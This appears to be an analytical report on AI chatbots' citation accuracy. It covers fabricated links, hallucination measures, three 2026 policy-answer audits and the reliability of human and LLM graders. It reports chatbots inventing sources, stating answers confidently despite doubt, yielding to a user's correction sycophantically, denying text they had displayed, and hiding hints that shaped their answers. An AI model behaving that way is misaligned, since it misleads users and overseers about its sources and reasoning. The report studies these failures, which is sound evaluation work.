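The same process might also produce fabricated addresses. Rao and colleagues suspect that models create them by blending the patterns of several real ones. They also suggest that citing more pages may make each citation less reliable, but their figures give this little support. For each question, GPT-5.1 returned 46 addresses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11. Gemini had the fewest dead links, but Claude had more than GPT-5.1 despite returning fewer addresses. Most of these addresses also came from the search data behind the answers, so they don't show what the models chose to cite.

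OpenAI's deep research agent, however, fabricated a smaller share of the addresses it cited than the company's search models did, even though it cited 41 per task and they cited only three or four. How a system passes addresses from its search to its answer probably matters more than how many it handles.

Better models still cite real sources that don't fit. In a biology exercise where expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model still made errors of judgment such as "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The exercise was about planning research, where relevance is partly a matter of opinion, but a similar habit in a policy answer would produce working links to pages that merely share the claim's subject.

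### When the question demands a source

When a user asks for a source after every answer, the model has to either supply one or visibly leave it out. A small experiment by Davis and Mahmoud suggests that this pressure may lead to bad citations, since stricter citation demands were associated with more invalid references.

Models may invent an answer even when the prompt allows them to decline. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The prompt specified a format for an answer but not for a refusal, which may have made an answer more likely. Testers can avoid this by specifying both, for example "Give the web address, or write 'no source found'".

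A long batch of questions could increase fabrication in two ways. First, it asks for more sources. A list of 50 questions with three sources each requires 150, so a chatbot that fabricates 5% of its sources will produce about seven or eight fakes, even if its rate per source is no higher than for a single question. Second, the rate itself may rise, because the model runs fewer searches per question or keeps to a format it set in its first few answers.

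The case for this second effect is based only on reasoning. A tester could measure it by asking the same model the same questions once as a batch and once in separate conversations, requiring the same number of sources each time. The tester should also record how many searches the model runs, since fewer searches in the batch would suggest that retrieval is the cause.

### Whether a model can tell that a reference is invented

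Several experiments suggest that models have some information about whether a reference is real. If so, training that penalizes fabrication could teach them to leave out doubtful references, whereas a model without this information could learn only to cite less.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining. When it gave an option a 70% chance, that option was right roughly 70% of the time. Further training made these probabilities a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

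Other researchers have looked for signals in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kalai and colleagues cite Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that both activations and direct questions to a model can help predict whether its answers are correct. This research concerns factual accuracy in general, so a detector that works on trivia questions might not work on the titles and web addresses in citations.

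In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Ayush Agrawal and colleagues describe a way to detect made-up references without access to the model's internals. After the model produces a reference, the tester asks several times, in separate conversations, who wrote the work. The model should keep naming the same authors if it remembers a real report, but will probably name different ones each time if it made up the title. The three different birthdays DeepSeek gave show the same kind of inconsistency.

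Asking a model several times who wrote a cited work can make an invented reference look real or a real one look invented. The model may keep naming the same false author if the invented title resembles a famous work, and it may name different authors for a real but obscure report. With web search on, the model can look up the authors, so the test becomes an ordinary catalogue search. Consistency is therefore useful for deciding which references to check first, but it can't replace looking them up.

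A newer finding suggests that models don't always express their doubts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. We would expect this from the incentive argument. Testers therefore shouldn't treat a confident tone, or the absence of a warning, as evidence that a source is real.

### Factual errors in current models

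The system cards for 2026 models report factual errors in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra's replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

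OpenAI warns that error rates on these flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. On a set made up only of the first model's errors, the first will fail nearly every time and the second about 10% of the time, although they are equally accurate overall. If some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, this effect could explain part of Astra's lead.

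The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests. OpenAI also revised the published card on September 22 to correct Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong configuration. Anyone quoting a system card should therefore note the version's date.

Anthropic uses *closed-book* questions, which the model must answer without web search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on a set called 100Q-Hard. The model answered 60.1% of questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. If each wrong answer lost one point, the model would score 33.1 out of 100. With the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold, it would score −20.9, which is worse than declining every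 question. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model told about the penalty might have declined more often.

Not all later Claude models became more cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right and more wrong answers, which left it with a slightly lower net score. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked Mythos 5.1 higher. Anthropic describes hallucination in the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

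According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 as the most capable model at the time, but put its hallucination rate at 50% because it often answered when uncertain. In its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined, so the 50% probably doesn't mean that half of Opus 5's answers were wrong. By that measure, Mythos Preview's hallucination rate on 100Q-Hard would be 68%, though it got only 27% of all questions wrong.

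The results also weaken an earlier contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI. When OpenAI published its explanation of hallucinations in September 2025, Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* described Claude as trained to admit ignorance and OpenAI's models as trained to guess. A year later, Anthropic's models were also guessing often, and OpenAI was testing whether its models would report that their search tool was broken.

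None of these measures covers citations. Closed-book questions involve no retrieved page, and OpenAI's two counts concern the facts in a reply, so a model could link every correct figure to an irrelevant page without scoring worse on either count.

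## Three audits of policy answers and their sources

Outside groups have measured some of what the developers' reports leave out. In 2026, Just Facts, the Urban Institute and Forum AI each asked leading chatbots policy questions and judged both the answers and their sources. All three found many bad sources, but they judged them by different standards.

### Just Facts: 419 sources, 192 of them valid

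Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to test how often chatbots repeat political falsehoods. The questions covered facts that people on the left or the right often get wrong. Just Facts put them to the paid versions of four chatbots and told each one to list the web addresses of its sources. James Agresti, the president of Just Facts, reported the results in Issues & Insights on August 14, 2026. He lists the versions as ChatGPT Plus 5.5, Gemini Pro 3.1, SuperGrok 4.3 and Claude Pro Opus 4.7.

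The chatbots got 74 of the 400 answers wrong, which leaves 326 right answers, or 81.5%. They did much worse on sources:

| Just Facts' verdict | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Page does not exist and left no trace in the Internet Archive or Google | 86 | 20.5% |
| Page does not exist but left a trace | 18 | 4.3% |
| Page does not answer the question | 77 | 18.4% |
| Page is unrelated to the issue | 18 | 4.3% |
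| Page contradicts the chatbot's answer | 15 | 3.6% |
| Page is false | 13 | 3.1% |
| Valid | 192 | 45.8% |

The chatbots gave 192 valid sources, which could have supported at most 192 answers. At least 134 of the 326 correct answers (41%) therefore had no valid source, so a reader could not have confirmed them by following the links.

Just Facts reports accuracy separately for questions about left-wing and right-wing falsehoods. The eight percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers fit only a split of 67 left-wing and 33 right-wing questions. The overall accuracy in the table is calculated from that split.

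| Chatbot | Right answers, right-wing falsehoods | Right answers, left-wing falsehoods | Right answers, all questions | Valid sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 81% | 57% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 80% | 32% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 84% | 44% |

The chatbots differed little in overall accuracy but more in the share of their sources that were valid. ChatGPT and Grok were one point apart in accuracy, but ChatGPT's sources were valid almost twice as often, so comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss the main difference between them.

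The uneven split also affects the political results. Just Facts writes that Grok, unlike the others, gave more falsehoods from the right than from the left. Grok did have a higher error rate on questions about right-wing falsehoods than on those about left-wing ones (27% against 16%), but it got fewer of them wrong (nine against 11). If the test had included equal numbers of each kind and the error rates had stayed the same, ChatGPT would have scored 84% overall and Grok 78%. Just Facts calculated that only ChatGPT's gap between the two kinds was statistically significant.

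The question format explains some of the gap between 81.5% and 46%. The chatbots declined none of the questions, and the ones Agresti quotes had two or three options, so a chatbot could often guess right. It could not guess a web address that way. Assuming the chatbots guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew 63% of the answers if every question had two options, and 72% if every question had three. Even 63% is well above 46%, so guessing explains only part of the gap.

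### One file, 100 questions

Just Facts uploaded the questions in a single Excel file. ChatGPT and Claude followed the instructions at the first prompt, but Gemini and Grok needed several more. Neither could fill in the spreadsheet, so the testers pasted the two chatbots' answers into it by hand. Gemini also answered questions it had not been asked, and it replied that it was "completely blind" to the file's contents only after five prompts.

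The test therefore differed slightly among the four chatbots. Gemini and Grok received extra prompts, which could have helped by giving them another try or hurt by filling the conversation with failed attempts.

The long list may also have made the sources worse for all four chatbots, for instance by leaving fewer searches for each question. Agresti reports no comparison with questions asked one at a time, so the size of this effect is unknown. The list can't be the only cause of invalid sources, because the share of valid sources ranged from 32% to 57% among chatbots given the same list. Still, most people ask a chatbot one question at a time, so it is safest to apply the 46% figure only to long lists.

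More importantly, Agresti does not say whether the chatbots searched the web. Grok introduced its answers as the product of "rigorous research from reliable sources", but a model can write that without searching. The 86 addresses with no trace suggest that the chatbots answered from memory, since they make up 20.5% of all the sources, compared with the 3–13% that Rao and colleagues found for systems with search. If the chatbots answered mostly from memory, the audit provides little evidence of how well they cite when they search, but if they searched throughout, the result reflects much worse on them.

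Just Facts suspects that the chatbots used sources they did not list, because they cited Wikipedia once and Reddit never, although Agresti describes these as the sites that chatbots typically cite most. They may have done so. Reddit turned up often in GPT-5.1's search data in Rao and colleagues' test, and a chatbot can read a forum and then list a government page. But questions about official statistics ought to lead to official pages, so Reddit may be absent because the chatbots chose suitable sources.

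There is better evidence that some chatbots had information about Just Facts itself. Grok cited its website once, Claude cited it three times, and both ChatGPT and Grok mentioned it in the temporary text that appears while they "think". Many of the questions come from a feature on that website. A chatbot that found the question there could match the reference answer without checking any official record, and its score would overstate its accuracy.

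When Just Facts asked about the temporary text, ChatGPT and Grok replied that they had not mentioned the institute. Agresti accuses ChatGPT of lying. A more mundane explanation is that a chatbot may have no access to text it displayed earlier, and so makes up a plausible reply. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most models rarely acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, which is a reason to ignore such replies, whether they confirm or deny that the chatbot mentioned something.

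### Who decided what was false

Just Facts wrote the questions, chose the reference answers and judged the sources, so its own leanings matter. In its mission statement, it promises to publish facts about public policy "with impartiality and excellence".

Others place it somewhat to the right. Media Bias Fact Check's *Just Facts*, a review by a website that grades publishers, rates the institute right of centre and its factual reporting as mixed. The reviewer praised the sourcing and found no loaded language, but complained that the facts were selective. For example, the reviewer found nothing on the institute's gun control page to suggest that stricter laws might help. AllSides' *Just Facts*, from another company that rates media bias, puts the institute in the centre with low confidence. It adds that the founders appear to be on the right, though this is not obvious from their research.

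A selective choice of questions could bias this audit, and the reference answers also need checking. One question was whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among vaccine or placebo recipients. The reference answer is "About the same". The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but only about 0.1% of people died in each group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

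Claude answered "Vaccine", and Just Facts counted this as a falsehood from the right. The answer matches the raw rates. With 35,000 people in each of the two groups, a death rate of 0.1% means about 35 deaths per group, and 13% more is four or five deaths. "About the same" better summarizes numbers that small, but the question did not say that a difference had to be statistically significant to count.

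In a follow-up, Claude added that real-world evidence had later "reversed" the finding. When Just Facts objected, Claude withdrew the statement and thanked it for the correction. Agresti presents this as Claude admitting a falsehood. But the same article describes research on how readily chatbots agree with their users, so Claude might have given way whether or not the objection was right. Claude's reply also cited three Wikipedia pages that Just Facts found had nothing to do with the issue.

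It would take many disputes like this to change the 81.5% much, because each wrong reference answer affects at most four of the 400 replies, or one percentage point. Disputes over the source verdicts could change the results more. If half of the 77 pages that "don't answer the question" did answer it, the share of valid sources would rise from 46% to 55%. The usual source validity rate also counts false pages as valid if they support the answers given. If all 13 false pages did, that rate would be 49%.

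Finding out whether a link works requires no political judgment, and 104 of the links led to missing pages. Even if a reader rejects every verdict Just Facts reached about a page's content, at most 315 of the 419 sources could be valid. That is 75%, which is lower than the accuracy of the answers.

In addition to its pre-analysis plan, Just Facts used a fresh browser and new accounts so that the chatbots could not tailor their replies to a known user. It also asked five people with doctorates to review the study, and the four who replied were all favourable. Their approval is weaker evidence because Just Facts picked the reviewers. One of the two whom Agresti quotes, the economist Henrique Schneider, treats the left-wing bias of most language models as a fact.

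The strongest safeguard is that Just Facts published the questions, the replies, its reasons and a spreadsheet with its verdict on every source, so anyone who distrusts the institute can regrade the sources.

### The Urban Institute: worse as the question narrows

Just Facts chose questions by their politics, whereas the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, was interested in how specific they were. In 2026, its researchers Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 questions whose answers depend on public data about education and the workforce. Experts graded the replies.

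Critical errors appeared in 17% of replies to general questions and 58% of replies to questions about specific institutions. The models explained concepts well and could usually describe where to find data. They did badly when asked for a particular number, such as the enrolment at one school or the earnings of graduates from one programme, and even worse when asked to write code or produce other finished work.

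Mendoza and colleagues had found the same divide in 2025, with retrieval scores close to zero. The newer models seem to have done better, since up to 42% of their replies on specific institutions had no critical errors. But the questions were different, and a reply without a critical error may still not be fully correct, so it is hard to say how much the models have improved.

The Urban Institute's results suggest that the models are least reliable when they write code to download data from an official database. GPT-4.1 also rarely wrote a valid query in the federal trial. This matters because having a chatbot write a short program to download the figure is the obvious alternative when it can't find, say, a college's graduation rate on the web.

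This pattern is unfortunate for the people most likely to ask. A student choosing between two colleges needs each college's graduation rate more than a definition of the term, and the models made critical errors on such questions more than half of the time.

Over 60% of the citations had serious problems, and replies with citations were no more accurate than replies without them, so the student can't treat a link as a sign that the answer is right.

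It would be a mistake to conclude that looking for sources does nothing for accuracy. Models may cite sources mainly when the question is hard. Here is an invented example with 100 replies, in which citing goes with *fewer* errors on both kinds of question:

| Kind of question | With citations | Without citations |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1 error in 10 replies (10%) | 8 errors in 40 replies (20%) |
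| Specific | 20 errors in 40 replies (50%) | 6 errors in 10 replies (60%) |
| All | 21 errors in 50 replies (42%) | 14 errors in 50 replies (28%) |

In the bottom row, the replies with citations look worse because most of them answer the hard questions. So a comparison across all questions can hide a benefit or even make it look like a harm. To find out whether sources help, a tester would have to ask the same model each question with search on and off, as Mendoza and colleagues did with their database servers.

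### Forum AI: state media and shops

The third audit is much larger. Over several months, Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and consumer matters to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, grades 12,542 replies on accuracy, political neutrality and the quality of their sources.

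| Chatbot | Replies with at least one factual error | Foreign policy replies citing state-controlled media | Replies citing a commercial source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini | 25% | not given | not given |
| Claude | 41% | not given | not given |
| Grok | 43% | 44% | 74% |
| All four | about 30% | 35% | over 45% |

If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, Gemini and Claude must have averaged about 22% on state-controlled media and about 25% on commercial sources.

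The chatbot with the fewest factual errors also cited state-controlled media on foreign policy most often. Claude had the best average score for source quality but had an error in two out of five replies. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that models that choose better sources often describe them less accurately.

Many of the errors were in the kind of fact that people look for when they ask about policy. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums for 2026 at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. When asked to compare childcare costs across countries, three of the four chatbots made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is.

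Error rates also varied by topic. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of replies about elections contained a factual error. Grok had the highest error rate, at nearly 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If each chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other three averaged about 31%.

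Forum AI's figures don't support its claim that finance and markets are "a particular weak spot". Claude's error rate was 43% on those topics, only two points higher than its overall rate, and Grok's was 37%, six points lower than its overall rate.

**Reply length and accuracy.** A reply fails on accuracy if it contains a single error, so longer replies are more likely to fail. Suppose each claim a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being wrong. A reply with five claims will contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with 25 claims about 40% of the time. Those are close to the figures for ChatGPT and Claude. Length may not explain the whole difference between them, but the share of wrong claims would have been a fairer measure than the share of faulty replies.

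Newspapers mostly reported that 90% of replies about elections failed, but this does not mean that 90% were false. A reply failed if it contained an error, leaned politically or cited a bad source. It's hard to see how these faults add up to 90%. Errors account for 36 percentage points. Across all topics, nearly a quarter of replies failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media. Even if no reply failed twice, the total is about 76%. Either election replies were much more partisan or worse sourced than the rest, or the 90% includes other faults, such as citing commercial sources.

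Language models judged the replies that Forum AI describes as "expert-judged". A bipartisan group of former officials, economists, journalists and national security specialists defined what a good reply looks like, and Forum AI adjusted its LLM judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If the judges were wrong in the other 14% of cases, and as likely to misjudge a correct reply as a faulty one, they would report errors in 14% of the replies from a chatbot that made none. They reported errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's replies, so their mistakes can't follow that pattern. The judges may miss more errors than they invent, or they may disagree with the experts mainly about neutrality, but the 86% figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

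The neutrality scores depend most on who the experts are. The news outlet Statement asked the four chatbots to comment and reported their replies in *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The gist of the replies, which totaled more than 4,000 words, was that the researchers were passing off their own biases as expertise. Replies from the systems under test are weak evidence, but the objection would be reasonable from anyone. Forum AI also has an interest in the outcome because it is promoting the technology that did the grading.

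### Is state media always a bad source?

Forum AI's strictest rule on sources covers state-controlled foreign outlets, including China's Xinhua, Global Times and CGTN and Russia's RT. Some of the citations it found are hard to defend. Claude cited Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited RT when asked why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

Other cases are less clear. A reply about Chinese policy may need to cite Xinhua for the government's official position, and a reader is better off seeing the original than a summary. The rule depends only on which outlet a reply cites, so a reply that quotes RT to correct it fails just like one that repeats RT's claim as fact.

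A later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 30, 2026), looked at the second problem directly. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false claims that foreign states had spread, and the chatbots mostly rejected them. NewsGuard and a University of Zurich researcher had found a similar range of failure rates in earlier audits of some of the same systems. So chatbots can cite state media fairly often and still repeat few of its falsehoods. The two tests used different prompts, and citing RT can lend it credibility even in an accurate reply, but I'd hesitate to read Forum AI's 35% as the share of foreign policy replies that spread propaganda.

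Commercial sources are a milder case of the same problem. Forum AI counts shops, consulting firms, investment banks and rating agencies as commercial, and says that such a source is not automatically a problem. An investment bank may be a good source for a bond yield, but there is a risk when the publisher has a stake in the answer. Claude and Grok both cited the blog of Ammo.com, which sells ammunition, in reply to a prompt about liberals' views on gun regulation. Better replies to the same prompt used Pew, Gallup and court documents.

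### Why the three rates can't be ranked

| | Just Facts | Urban Institute | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, multiple choice, in one file | 100, on education and workforce data | 3,136 prompts on news, policy and consumer matters |
| What counted as a bad source | A page that is missing, off the point, contrary to the answer or false | A citation with a serious problem | A foreign state-controlled outlet; commercial sources counted separately |
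| Who judged | Just Facts | Experts | LLM judges tuned to match experts |
| Share of what | Sources | Citations | Replies with at least one such source |
| Result | 54% | Over 60% | 15% state-controlled, over 45% commercial |

The same citation can pass one audit and fail another, so the bottom row does not show that the Urban Institute found the worst sources and Forum AI the best. Suppose a chatbot says that the United States is a federal republic and links to a Global Times article that says so. Just Facts would accept the link because the page exists and supports the answer, but Forum AI would count it as a failure because Global Times is state-controlled. If the chatbot instead gave an address on the NCES website that never existed, Just Facts would reject it, but it would not add to Forum AI's count of state-controlled outlets.

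Another difference is that Forum AI's rate is a share of replies, while Just Facts' is a share of sources. If every reply cited ten sources and 1.6% of all sources were state-controlled, about 15% of replies would contain at least one, so Forum AI's 15% could correspond to a very small share of sources. Similarly, if 54% of sources were bad by Just Facts' standard, practically every reply with ten sources would contain a bad one.

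Accuracy is also hard to compare. Just Facts found 81.5% of answers right, but chatbots only had to choose the right option from a short list. Forum AI found about 70% of replies free of errors. A chatbot that picked the right option and then added a false explanation would pass the Just Facts test but fail Forum AI's. Suzgun and colleagues found that removing the options is enough to lower scores.

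Just Facts' and Forum AI's audits also rank the chatbots differently. Claude came third out of four for valid sources in Just Facts' audit but first for average source quality in Forum AI's. ChatGPT came first in Just Facts' audit but had the highest known rate of state-controlled sources on foreign policy in Forum AI's. The audits may have tested different versions, since Forum AI ran its test over several months. But the results are compatible even if the versions were the same, because a chatbot can give working links to pages that support its answers and still choose publishers that Forum AI's experts would avoid.

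A fair comparison would need the same replies graded under all three sets of rules. Just Facts has published its replies and source verdicts, so somebody could start with those 419 links.

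## How far the results can be trusted

An audit's figures would change if other people had graded the sources, or if the testers had picked other questions or run the test a month later. Simple arithmetic gives a rough size for the first two effects. The third is harder to estimate, but good records make it less of a problem.

### How often graders agree

Experts often disagree about whether a page supports a claim. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the SourceCheckup study, three doctors judged 284 pairs of medical statements and sources. Any two of them agreed on 83–88% of the pairs, or 85.2% on average, so replacing one doctor with another would change about one verdict in seven.

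The percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two graders who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the pages. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders check the same 100 citations from each of two chatbots. They disagree on ten citations per chatbot, and each grader is the stricter one on five of those ten.

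| | Both say supported | Both say unsupported | Disagree | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Chatbot B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |

For chatbot A, each grader accepts 90 citations, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. The graders may have been equally careful both times, but chatbot A produced few bad citations for them to agree on. A tester should publish the full table, since neither the percentage agreement nor kappa is enough alone.

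Graders can also agree and be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the errors. Their task was harder than reading one cited page, because they had to check each claim against the wider research literature.

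The specialists did much better at settling disputes. When an AI checker disagreed with the existing verdict, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. A tester with a limited budget may therefore gain more from rechecking disputed verdicts than from getting a third opinion on every claim.

Adding graders reduces only some kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes momentary lapses, lasting differences between people, and ambiguous items that mislead everyone. A second grader will catch many lapses. But if both graders share a political outlook, they may make the same mistake about a contested source, which is a reason to recruit graders who disagree about politics.

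### Language models as graders

The largest comparison of human and LLM judges on this task comes from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the grades that human assessors and GPT-4o gave to the same 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cites.

| Verdict | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
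|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same verdict on 56% of the pairs. With these totals, they would agree on 34% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. An audit that used GPT-4o would have reported about half as many unsupported citations as one that used the human assessors. But both would have ranked the competing systems similarly, so a judge can be good enough for comparing chatbots and still give the wrong failure rate.

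For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. The assessors may have made fewer careless mistakes after seeing the verdict, or they may have been swayed by it. The doctors in the SourceCheckup study had to say whether GPT-4's verdict was correct, so seeing it may also have raised their agreement with GPT-4 and with one another. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 84.7% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as the doctors agreed with one another.

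Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to regrade 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. When the assessors had graded without seeing GPT-4o's verdict, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the three graders gave three different verdicts. The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. That conclusion relies heavily on one person, who was also more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors and found full support in half of the disputed pairs.

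Both kinds of grader made mistakes. The assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

A second LLM judge is a weak check on the first. Llama 3.1 405B mostly sided with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of whether Brazilian audit rules were relevant to search queries, found kappas of 0.63–0.91 between LLM judges but mostly 0.41–0.60 between LLM judges and people. The models tended to give higher marks than the people, so the models agreed with each other partly because they shared a bias.

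Other judges are too strict. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people regraded 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations that DeepSeek V4 Flash had graded. One disagreed with the model on six pairs and the other on eight, and both gave the higher grade every time. Agreement with the model was still high (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the two people), probably because a short quotation is easier to judge than a long passage. *Verified Misguidance* reports similar kappas, from 0.79 to 0.88, for its judge, GPT-4o mini.

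Some disagreements are about the rules, and more careful reading won't resolve them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared a model's grades with a person's on 521 details of bibliographic references and found a kappa of 0.67. Leaving out publication type and DOI raised it to 0.84. The two graders had treated preprints differently when grading DOIs. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of claims made in peer reviews, automatic and human labels differed mainly over what counts as partial support. A tester who finds a low kappa should first check whether the instructions are clear.

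If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. At *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), an evaluation of reports written from multilingual news, a technical error left almost a third of the human verdicts missing, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill them in. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If half of those pairs were supported, GPT-5 Mini accepted 81% of the supported pairs and 18% of the unsupported ones. With that judge, a chatbot whose citations were 80% sound would score 0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 18% = 68.4%. The correction reverses the calculation:

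true share = (share the judge accepts − *a*) ÷ (*r* − *a*)

Here *r* is the share of supported citations that the judge accepts and *a* is the share of unsupported ones that it accepts. The formula gives (0.684 − 0.18) ÷ (0.81 − 0.18) = 0.80.

The two rates must be measured on citations like those in the audit. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on deliberately altered ones. Similarly, a judge that catches obvious errors could miss a citation that is wrong only about the year.

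LLM judges may also favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own output. Wu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 favoured its own output. It agreed with the doctors on 89% of statements written by Claude and 88% of its own. Onweller and colleagues suggest using several judges to reduce the biases of any one model, but that won't remove a bias the judges share.

### What 100 questions can show

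Even with perfect grading, chance affects a result, because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Just Facts asked each chatbot 100 questions. ChatGPT got 81 right, with a margin of error of 7.7 percentage points, or a range of about 73% to 89%. The other three scored between 80% and 84%, well inside that range, so the audit can't show which of the four is most accurate. The margin of error is also valid only if the questions are a random sample of some larger set, and it doesn't account for mistakes in the reference answers.

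The political comparison is even less certain because it splits the 100 questions into two groups. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Issues & Insights and an inferred split of 33 and 67 questions. That split could be checked against the institute's data file.

| Chatbot | Right, right-wing falsehoods | Right, left-wing falsehoods | *z* | Chance of a gap this large if there is no real difference |
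|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31 of 33 | 50 of 67 | 2.31 | 2.1% |
| Gemini | 30 of 33 | 51 of 67 | 1.77 | 7.6% |
| Claude | 30 of 33 | 54 of 67 | 1.32 | 19% |
| Grok | 24 of 33 | 56 of 67 | −1.28 | 20% |

The *z* score is the gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/33 + 1/67))

ChatGPT got 93.9% of one group right, 74.6% of the other and 81% overall. The gap between the groups is 19.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.34 points, so *z* is 2.31. A *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. Only ChatGPT's gap is significant, as Just Facts reported.

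But Just Facts ran this comparison for four chatbots. If none had a real lean and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would still be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Each result must then reach 1.25%, which requires a *z* score of about 2.50, and ChatGPT's score is lower. The correction would be unnecessary if Just Facts had chosen ChatGPT in advance as the one to test.

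These results do not show that the chatbots are politically neutral. With only 33 questions in the smaller group, the audit would usually miss a real gap of ten percentage points.

The difference in source validity is much more secure. Just Facts judged 57% of ChatGPT's sources valid and 32% of Grok's. If each of the four chatbots gave about 105 of the 419 sources, *z* is about 3.6, which exceeds even the stricter threshold of 2.64 that accounts for comparing all six pairs of chatbots.

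### Repeated answers and shared questions

These formulas assume that every answer is a separate piece of evidence. Answers to the same question usually aren't, because a question that is hard on the first attempt is likely to be hard on the tenth. Citations in the same reply also tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call this *clustering* and measure its cost with the *design effect*:

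design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

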